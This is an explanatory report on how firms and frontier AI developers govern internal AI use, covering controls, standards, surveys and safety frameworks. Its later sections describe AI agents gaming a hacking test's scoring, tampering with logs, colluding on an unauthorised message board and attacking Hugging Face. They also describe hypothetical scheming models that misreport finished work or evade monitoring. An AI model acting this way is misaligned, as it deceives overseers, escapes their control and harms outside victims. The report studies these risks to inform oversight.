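Gavoor argues that companies adopt self-regulation partly because, when it is effective, it makes outside regulation less likely. City Journal presents this as an attraction. But if companies behave well because they fear legislation, they will have less reason to do so as the scheme succeeds and the fear fades. A permanent authority such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem because it stays in place after a few good years.

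The case for self-regulation is mostly about who can control a risk, while the objection about mandate is about who may decide how large that risk should be. Different bodies can do these two tasks. In food safety, the state requires that meat not be contaminated, and each plant works out how to achieve that. Likewise, the retailer could choose how to test its hiring tool, while the law set a limit on unequal treatment.

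This division is harder to apply to a frontier developer. A legislature could declare that internal agents must pose less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, but nobody could tell whether a company had complied. Until such risks can be measured better, public authorities would do better to set limits that an inspector can check. For example, they could require a person's approval before an agent changes its own monitoring, and let the company's engineers decide how to enforce that requirement.

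## How firms control the AI they use

A firm's own staff have to carry out the rules for internal AI, whoever writes them. They do this through internal controls, which are procedures that show managers what the organisation is doing and stop unauthorised activity. For example, companies have long controlled payments by having one employee request a payment, another approve it, and an auditor later check a sample. A firm would set up its controls for AI in roughly this order.

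| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What record results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purchase records, network traffic, staff declarations | A central team, which names an owner for each system | A register of systems, owners, data and permissions |
| Risk sorting | The system's purpose, its powers and the people it affects | The owner proposes a tier and risk staff confirm it | A tier with written reasons |
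| Approval | Test results, vendor documents, legal advice | A manager for low tiers, a committee for high ones | A dated decision with conditions |
| Limits on data and tools | The approved purpose | Security engineers | Permission settings and a history of changes |
| Logging | Inputs, outputs, tool use, human approvals | Engineers, to a standard set by risk staff | Time-stamped logs that the system cannot edit |
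| Monitoring | Logs, complaints, repeated tests | The owner, using agreed warning levels | Alerts and the response to each |
| Incident response | An alert or a report from staff | A manager with authority to shut the system down | A timeline, a cause and a list of corrections |
| Internal audit | Samples of all these records | Auditors who report to the board | Findings with deadlines |
| Executive and board oversight | Incidents, exceptions, audit findings | A named executive and a board committee | Minutes and decisions about acceptable risk |

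In a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs. That is usually fine, but whoever wanted the tool should not also judge whether it works.

### Inventory, risk sorting and approval

Every later step depends on the inventory, because a firm can't review an AI system it doesn't know about. Purchase records show the tools a firm pays for, but they miss free chatbots that employees use in a browser and AI features that vendors add to software the firm already owns, such as payroll. A careful firm therefore also searches its network traffic and asks its staff. Even large gaps in an inventory can be hard to notice. In a survey of large US public companies by the accounting firm EY, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems (summarised in Neely 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

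The register should list each AI agent's permissions as well as its name. A reviewer who sees only the name "purchasing agent" won't know that the agent can place orders of up to $10,000 with forty suppliers.

Sorting systems by risk lets reviewers focus on those whose mistakes would do most harm. The retailer might put meeting summaries in the bottom tier, its purchasing agents in the middle and the hiring tool at the top, because that tool affects outsiders who can't see the decision or bargain over it. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the software company OneTrust in which risk classification and impact assessments were the most common AI governance activities. They are also among the easiest, since staff can complete them on paper before anyone uses the system.

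Sorting AI tools into risk tiers fails when the person who wants a tool understates its risks, or when the tool's use changes but its tier is not updated. Software that the retailer bought to schedule interviews, for example, may start ranking candidates after an update. The firm can guard against this by listing the changes that require another review, such as new permissions or effects on a new group of people.

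At the approval stage, reviewers need evidence that the system works for this particular use. A vendor may have tested its hiring tool on engineers, while the retailer mostly hires shop assistants. The retailer could run the tool on several hundred past applications and compare the ranking with its recruiters' decisions, though the recruiters may have been biased too. Reviewers can then refuse the tool, approve it, or approve it on conditions, such as a ban on automatic rejections. Approvals should also expire. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) puts the average useful life of an AI model at about 14 months, so an approval with no end date will often outlast the model that the reviewers tested.

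Approval becomes a formality if reviewers never change anything. Neely suggests that executives ask when a review last changed a deployment decision. In EY's survey, formal assurance reviews found problems at 92% of the organisations that used them. EY sells such reviews, and a "problem" could be as small as a missing signature, but a review process that found nothing would be more worrying.

### Limits, logs and monitoring

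Ordinary computer security controls who can read which files, which is not enough for an agent because it can do harm with information it is allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides a system's authority into four parts: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. It calls limits on the last three "action control". The retailer's purchasing agent might be allowed to read sales records but not to infer which customers are pregnant, and to use the ordering system but not to commit more than $10,000.

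The spending cap should be built into the ordering software, which rejects any larger order regardless of the agent's reasoning. An instruction in the agent's prompt is much weaker, because the model may misread it or a supplier's message may contain text that leads the agent to disregard it. A software cap can still fail if engineers write it carelessly. A limit of $10,000 per order does not prevent twenty orders of $9,000, so the retailer also needs a daily limit. Permissions tend to accumulate too, because staff ask for new ones when a task fails but rarely give up those they no longer need.

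A useful log shows which version of the model acted, what it received, which tools it used and who approved the result. It should also identify the agent separately from the employee who started it. If agents use employees' passwords, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or a program placed the order. Logs can also create a privacy risk. A complete record of a hiring tool contains a lot of personal information, so the retailer has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

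Monitoring compares the logs with what the firm expected. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group is a warning sign. If the hiring tool advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70%, and the firm should find out why. For the purchasing agents, the firm might set an alert for any order three times the usual size.

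Many firms also rely on a person to approve an agent's actions one by one, which works only at low volume. An employee who has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. After a few weeks of sensible orders, most people would start clicking "approve" without reading. A firm can test for this by slipping in a few obviously wrong orders and counting how many the employee catches.

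### Incidents, audits and the board

An incident plan states who can shut a system down and how work will continue without it. If the hiring tool failed its monthly check, the retailer would suspend it, tell the vendor, and have recruiters reread the applications it had ranked low. That would be possible only if the retailer still had enough recruiters, and managers hesitate to shut down a system when the business can't run without it.

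Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026) describes a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists. Of those polled, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could explain a serious incident to regulators. The first figure probably overstates how many organisations don't know their shutdown time, because an engineer may know it when an auditor or privacy specialist does not. The IBM Institute recommends simulating an agent failure, which would let a firm measure that time.

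The 2,000 technology executives in the institute's survey also reported that their organisations had detected an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Of these, 17% took more than four hours to contain. The organisations expected to have 1,661 agents each by 2027, up 38%, which implies that they had about 1,200 at the time of the survey, or roughly one detected incident a year for every 22 agents. Agents that make hundreds of decisions a day would have to be remarkably reliable to cause so few incidents, so it seems more likely that firms miss or do not count most of the agents' mistakes.

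Internal auditors can pick ten systems from the register and check that each one has the permissions it should. They can also pick ten AI services from the network traffic and check that each one is in the register. Only the second test will reveal an undeclared system. Audits fail when the auditors report to the executive whose systems they examine, or when they read the policies but not the logs.

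Firms' own opinions about whether they would pass an audit are of little use. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* that 74% of the 525 US professionals surveyed by the assessment company Schellman believed they could pass, but Schellman considered only 27% ready. In a survey of 950 organisations by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, roughly four in five were not strongly confident of passing an audit within 90 days. Intelligibberish reported that doubt as failure in its headline, but the survey did not measure failure. Schellman and Grant Thornton both sell help with audits.

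A named executive should answer for the whole process. KPMG, another accounting and consulting firm, found that 54% of organisations worldwide and 64% in the UK hold top executives accountable for AI, according to The Datatech Times' *KPMG* (2026). But accountability is not much use without power, and two-thirds of the executives in the IBM Institute's survey said they were accountable for systems they did not fully control. The executive needs the authority to stop a project that another department wants and the right to take a dispute to the board.

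The board committee decides how much risk the firm will accept. It may decide badly if it reviews the number of completed training courses instead of incidents and exceptions to policy. Even a good committee has a limited mandate to address risks to people outside the firm, because directors owe their main duties to the company.

### What NIST, ISO and Singapore contribute

Firms do not have to invent these steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework is voluntary and has four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it affects, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the firm does about the results. Its main contribution is to have firms describe the setting in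 which a system will be used before they choose a test. For instance, a hiring tool's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy for people with gaps in their work history. NIST does not set acceptable error rates, so two firms can both follow the framework and accept very different levels of harm.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The instruction affects which harms the framework mentions, but not its basic cycle of assigning responsibility, listing systems and monitoring them.

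ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is stricter about procedure. It covers an organisation's system for managing its AI work, and overlaps heavily with standards for quality and information security. A firm must assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. The standard also lists possible controls, and the firm must explain in writing why it has left any of them out. This explanation is probably the most useful part for an outsider, because it records each omission as a decision that somebody can question. Outside bodies can certify the management system rather than individual AI tools, so a certified firm can still run a biased hiring tool.

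Both texts predate the widespread use of agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It asks firms to limit risks at the start, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Firms have often had reviewers assess a system before engineers restrict it. The framework makes these restrictions part of the initial risk assessment, because an agent that can only read files poses a different risk from the same agent with permission to delete them. It also recommends human checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, and checks on whether the people at them are still paying attention.

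EqualAI, a non-profit that works with companies on AI governance, reached similar conclusions in a July 2026 white paper. Fox Business' *AI innovation is outpacing governance, leaving companies exposed, EqualAI warns* lists the paper's five areas for attention: visibility of the tools in use, accountability, putting principles into practice, regular testing and feedback, and AI literacy. EqualAI's chief executive, Miriam Vogel, argues that courts increasingly hold the company that deployed an agent liable, rather than its developer. If that trend continues, it will give ordinary firms a financial reason to adopt such controls, at least for harms that victims can trace.

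Firms therefore have plenty of good advice, most of it consistent, but none of these texts gives outsiders the right to check whether a firm follows the advice.

### What bank supervisors can examine

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance to banks, known as SR 11-7, on the risk of relying on a faulty model. It covered quantitative methods such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The regulators expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one validated by people who had not built it. These reviewers were to provide "effective challenge", which requires the knowledge to find a model's weaknesses and enough influence to get them fixed.

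Under the guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining whether its method makes sense, monitoring whether it still suits its use, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 3.5% do, the bank has to explain the difference and either correct the model or restrict its use. A government examiner can ask for the inventory, choose a model, and read the validation report and the bank's response. The examiner can then see whether the bank left any of the reviewers' objections unanswered, without having to rebuild the model.

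This method transfers only partly to other AI. The retailer can see how the people it hired performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Lenders have the same problem with borrowers they turn down. Generative models add another problem, because an agent's work often has no single correct answer to check it against. When US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, they excluded generative and agentic AI from the new version. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model-risk principles since May 2024 and expects banks to make a senior manager responsible for them.

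*Agent Risk Management* argues that Australia's prudential standards suit agents well because they cover an institution's people, processes and suppliers as well as its models. One of these standards, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025 and deals with operational failures and outside service providers. If a bank's agent pays the wrong customer because somebody gave it an old password, the model may have worked correctly, and a rule that covers only models would miss the cause.

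Controls can fail even when a regulator supervises them. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, although it had a model inventory, reviewers and a regulator with the right to ask questions. Its traders had been exceeding a risk limit until the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk. Reviewers had approved the model under time pressure, and it contained a spreadsheet error that made prices look less volatile than they were. Investigators could at least reconstruct what had happened from the bank's records, which would be difficult at a firm that kept none.

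### The retailer's approval queue

Time pressure also affects firms with much less at stake. Suppose the retailer's staff submit 40 requests to use AI each month and its reviewers can clear 25, so the queue grows by 15 a month. After six months, 90 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 90 ÷ 25 = 3.6 months for review. A store manager who wants help writing shift notices has good reason to use a personal chatbot account without telling the firm.

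The retailer can shorten the queue by approving classes of low-risk use in advance. For example, it might let any employee use the company's chatbot to draft text that contains no personal data. If advance approvals cover 60% of requests, only 16 a month need individual review, and the reviewers can handle nine more. Applying the same rule to the backlog removes 54 of the 90 waiting requests. At nine a month, the reviewers can clear the other 36 in four months.

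That calculation assumes that every request takes equally long to review, which is unlikely because the remaining ones are the hardest. The reviewers' original 25 requests a month included 15 easy and 10 hard ones. If a hard request takes *r* times as long as an easy one, the reviewers have time for the equivalent of 15 + 10*r* easy requests a month. The 16 hard requests take as long as 16*r* easy ones, so the reviewers can keep up only if 16*r* is no more than 15 + 10*r*, which means *r* is at most 2.5. If hard requests take three times as long, the queue will still grow, but by one request a month instead of 15, and the retailer would need slightly more staff rather than a new process.

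Pre-approval gives employees a reason to describe their requests as low-risk. A recruiter might call a tool that ranks candidates a "writing assistant" because it also summarises applications. Reviewers could check a random tenth of the pre-approved uses, about two or three a month, and withdraw pre-approval from teams that abuse it. They should also state plainly that any use that affects a decision about a person's job, or that can spend money, always goes to review.

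### Unapproved use by staff

Unapproved AI use undermines most of the other controls. If a retailer's recruiter pastes 200 applications into a personal chatbot account and asks for the best ten, the retailer has no log, no test for bias and no control over where the applicants' data goes, even if its approved hiring tool passes every check.

Most figures on staff use of unapproved AI come from companies that sell a remedy. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents to OneTrust's survey said staff had turned to unapproved AI because the firm was too slow to provide an approved alternative. That supports the retailer example, but the figure counts managers who had noticed such use at least once, not the employees who did it. KESQ's syndicated article *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance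 policies* (2026) gives a much higher figure, which is also based on what executives believe about their staff.

Surveys of employees give better evidence. In 2025 researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking company policy with it, for example by uploading company information to public tools. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject, but academics led the study. People tend to under-report their own rule-breaking, so the true share could be higher.

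The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who had no product to sell, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as teaching, accounting and software development. They found that 47% used AI chatbots when their employers did not encourage it, compared with 83% when employers did. Many employers had no rule about chatbots, so workers who used them without encouragement were not necessarily breaking one. Still, the study suggests that nearly half of such workers use AI even when their employer says nothing about it. Encouragement probably moves some of that use onto approved systems, where the firm can log it, but it also increases total use.

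### What changes for the software company

The frontier-adjacent software company has more to control and less time to do it. Its agents edit and run programs using an early-access model that the company has trained further on its own code. Suppose it has 200 agents, each making 50 changes a day. At five minutes per change, checking them all would take more than 100 full-time reviewers.

The company therefore has to build most controls into software. The IBM Institute recommends that no agent go live unless it is "registered, owned, observable, and stoppable", and a program can enforce registration by issuing passwords only to registered agents. Each agent can work on a separate copy of the code, with automatic tests before any change reaches the real product. People can then review the most important changes, such as those to login systems or payments, and a random sample of the rest. The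 company should never let an agent alter its own permissions, its logs or the tests used to judge its work, and any change to these should need approval from two people.

Some companies use a second AI model to review what the first one writes. This is fast and often catches ordinary mistakes, but two models from the same developer may share a weakness. If each misses 10% of flaws independently, together they miss 1%, but if they miss the same flaws, together they still miss 10%.

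The software company has early access to a model that few outsiders have tested, whereas the retailer can read about other customers' experience with its hiring tool. Further training can also weaken the developer's safeguards, even when the extra training data is harmless, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. The software company should therefore repeat its safety tests each time it trains the model rather than rely on the developer's results. It also needs direct contact with the developer so that it can report strange behaviour and learn about changes to the model in advance.

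Large US technology companies do not appear to be especially cautious about AI. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, according to State of AI. The results, published in March, showed that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, and that 85% of the leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. In the past year, 45% had a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data, which CIO Dive links to employees' unauthorised use of outside AI tools. Most of these companies probably don't have early access to a frontier model or the extra risk that comes with it.

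### What surveys show about performance

Most evidence on how well firms' controls work comes from surveys of executives, usually sponsored by companies that sell AI, advice or governance software. Besides those already mentioned, Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) presents findings for the software company AvePoint. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a later EY survey, and GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* covers one by the consulting firm Deloitte.

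| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 47%: the organisation had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment | Audits and AI assurance |
| IBM, January to April 2026 | 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies | 77%: AI adoption was outpacing governance | AI, cloud services and consulting |
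| OneTrust, June and July 2026 | 1,200 senior decision-makers at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million | 96%: governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year | Governance software |
| AvePoint, July 2026 | Organisations using AI | Nearly nine in ten had delayed AI deployments, by almost six months on average | Data security and governance software |
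| EY, December 2026 | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions; 6% could monitor most or all agents, detect problems and recover | Audits and AI assurance |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries | 21% had mature governance for agents | Consulting |

EY (2026) released its 47% figure on 15 September, and it spread widely in October. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, writes that 47% of decision-makers "know" their organisation has bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster, while Neely describes this as happening "at some point" to meet a deadline. Either way, a company that skipped one review in three years counts the same as one that skips them every week. Some respondents may also not know what other departments have done. With 202 respondents,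 even a random sample would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

IBM's 77% reflects respondents' opinions about relative speed, and those respondents run the technology departments that would gain staff and authority from stronger governance. A regulator can learn little from that figure about how many systems went without review. OneTrust's 96% comes from a question so broad that a review lasting one extra afternoon could count. A delay can also mean the controls are working, if reviewers used the time to fix a dangerous tool.

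Estimates of how many firms have AI governance depend almost entirely on how it is defined. In EY's September survey, 98% had a formal policy. Vogel cites a McKinsey finding that fewer than a third of companies have any AI governance, and a World Economic Forum finding that fewer than 1% have strong governance. Large public companies are more likely than others to have policies, but it is much easier to have a policy than a working control. PPC Land's *most companies run genai almost none can control it report finds* describes another survey in which 85% of organisations could not verify that they applied their AI controls consistently, and 29% had no single person accountable for AI risk.

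Sponsors also report that good governance improves business results. IBM (2026) found that organisations with controls built into their systems had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance, deployed 16 times as many agents, and had operating margins 18% higher. Built-in controls could well reduce incidents, but richer and better-run companies can afford good engineers as well as good controls, so governance may explain little of the difference in profits. EconoTimes makes the same point about a KPMG survey that linked governance to better results.

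A firm could get better evidence about its own AI use fairly cheaply by having its auditors take a month of network logs, list every AI service that staff had used, and count how many the firm had approved. A firm that found many unapproved services would have little reason to publish the result.

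## How frontier developers govern their own use of AI

Frontier developers need the same registers, permission limits and logs as any other company that uses AI. Many also have a safety framework, and in December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover some internal use, but they are generally stricter about releasing a model than about using it internally. After agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, outsiders could compare the companies' rules with what had happened.

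### Why internal use is riskier at a frontier developer

A flaw in the software company's agents can end up in its product, while a flaw in a frontier developer's agents can end up in its next model, because those agents work on the code, data and tests that shape it. The developer's agents may also be more capable than any on sale and have fewer safeguards.

Suppose an internal model tends to report a task as finished when it isn't. The developer uses it to grade practice answers while training its successor, and the successor learns that such reports earn high marks. Researchers then have the successor read test logs, and it fails to flag the same behaviour. The developer used the models to save time and didn't plan this outcome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by an AI system, deliberate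 or not, because such a system could interfere with the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety.

Models that are good at hacking pose another problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two scenarios because they consider them particularly likely to harm society and national security if nobody governs internal deployment properly. In the first, a developer unknowingly automates its research with a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend and gathers access and resources as it works. In the second, which does not require a misbehaving model, AI speeds up research so much that a company could pull far ahead of its rivals without any government noticing, and gain power that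 democratic institutions cannot check. They also expect developers to have growing commercial reasons to keep their best models in house, since AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour to automate.

### From a threshold to a decision

A safety framework starts from a capability threshold, a level of ability the company considers dangerous. The company tests its models against the threshold, works out which safeguards a model needs, decides whether to go ahead, and records its reasons.

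OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

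OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study, which may involve outside experts. Staff also write a report on the safeguards. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI publishes results for major deployments and redacts them where it thinks necessary.

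Because insiders make every decision, the process depends on having enough of the right people. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by 18 August the company had put its largest planned training run on hold and paused many Astra workloads, but some training and testing of Astra went ahead under new security requirements.

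Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether those requirements amount to the missing Critical standard, and the 2025 framework gives outsiders nothing to compare them with. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI slowed down in response to the tests. It later released the model as GPT‑6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* describes as stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions during internal work.

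### Measuring the automation of AI research

The most important threshold for internal use is the point at which AI largely takes over AI research, and the three companies define it differently.

Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI capabilities in a way likely to bring further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

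OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a speed-up, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its lower threshold at progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI, but gives no number.

If AI doubled a company's pace of progress, the company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold, and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but fall well short of the speed-up that OpenAI's requires. This possibility is no longer remote, because METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic was about twice its earlier pace, which is close to Anthropic's threshold, although the estimate and the threshold use different baselines.

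Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, the company has not crossed it if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that whatever is holding progress back may continue to do so. This argument is sensible. Still, the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) had already written in its change log in February that showing an earlier version had not been crossed required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a company redefines a threshold as it nears it, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is fixing the definition or weakening its commitment.

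### Rules for internal use and for release

The table compares the main rules in the three frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal uses covered | Models with much greater misalignment or automated-research risks than earlier ones, including any used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Agents that substantially advance capabilities, including "significant agents deployed only internally" | "High-risk internal deployments", such as automating AI research |
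| Before internal use | A designated officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions; no published analysis required | Capability tests; safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High hacking ability | For a model at a research or misalignment threshold, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
| During internal use | A published analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model is much riskier; a Risk Report every three to six months | Security controls at High; safeguards throughout development at Critical | Periodic risk assessments once a model might evade oversight, with extra monitoring if needed |
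| For release | A published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Capability tests, safeguards against misuse where a threshold requires them, and published results for major deployments | A capability assessment before the first external release, and a review of safeguards against misuse where needed |

Google DeepMind has the clearest rule about what must happen before internal use. Internal deployment may begin "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". But the rule applies only once a model has reached a threshold, and the company promises a full capability assessment only before a model's first external release. Staff could therefore start using a model for sensitive work before the assessment that would trigger a review. Google DeepMind reduces this risk by also checking versions of a model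 during development.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts when the company determines that an internal model is much riskier, not when staff begin using it. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company reached that conclusion on 1 April, the public might not see an analysis until 1 May. By then, thousands of agents could have been working for two months. Anthropic does promise to review in its next Risk Report whether its decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

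OpenAI's framework is uneven across types of risk. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability, but lists only security controls for a model that reaches the self-improvement threshold of giving every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but called the framework "underspecified", partly because it does not specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

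The frameworks also differ on misuse by employees. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access limits enough for its own staff. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every developer should have an internal usage policy that even its chief executive cannot get around. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic will not commit to following alone.

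Outsiders play little part in most of these decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, found that the framework still relied on internal judgement and that its new governance section was thin. That section does not name the body that decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic gives more detail and requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information.

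Anthropic and OpenAI now document their legal obligations separately from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, serves as its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, while its older, voluntary framework can go beyond current law. This separation lets a company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, but it may also mean that a regulator cannot enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

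A company's own records can show where it fell short. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, but a company with an outside supervisor would have had to persuade the supervisor before making the change.

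### What Stix and colleagues proposed

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that there appeared to be no rules for the internal use of advanced AI. They recommended several layers of protection, so that one could catch what another missed.

| Proposal | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend safety frameworks to internal use, with tests for scheming beforehand | Partly adopted by all three companies |
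| Limit who may use advanced internal models, and for what | Baseline access controls at Google DeepMind; a formal policy recommended by Anthropic but not promised |
| Create a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment | Not in the three frameworks, which rely on existing committees and officers |
| Give cleared staff and government agencies details of a model before internal use | Partly adopted, but Anthropic's reports can come after use begins |
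| Prepare emergency plans with governments | No joint plan in the three frameworks |

The first proposal has made the most progress. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Its current framework also has a threshold for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their surroundings to undermine human control. Anthropic added Risk Reports in February 2026, in the same revision that dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. OpenAI's framework appeared in the same month as the proposals, so its rules on internal agents were probably not a response to them. New laws and the EU's Code of Practice were also pushing companies in this direction.

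Testing before internal use has been less consistent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), one company reported that outside evaluators had finished testing for scheming, situational awareness and hacking before broad internal deployment, while another reported that its outside safety tests came after it.

Anthropic has gone furthest on sharing information inside the company. At least 200 employees must receive its Risk Reports without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Many people can therefore object if the public version of a report is misleading. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full version, but Anthropic narrowed the group, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. As models become more capable, the security argument for telling fewer people gets stronger,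 which weakens this kind of check when it is most needed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators later found. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. Over several days they worked together to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board.

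UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named and has since deactivated.

Hugging Face detected the attack. OpenAI did not know about it until a week after it occurred, according to Fortune. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not apply it to every test in which models could use tools.

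OpenAI's framework offered little protection here. Its thresholds concern severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and this attack caused far less. The framework does not establish that a test counts as a deployment, so its rule about "large-scale internal deployment" may not have covered the 1,200 agents. Its section on transparency covers test results and safeguards but sets no deadline for telling a victim.

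OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI in August. In their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

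In July The Decoder reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Locking away the solutions would not stop agents that were trying to influence the scoring.

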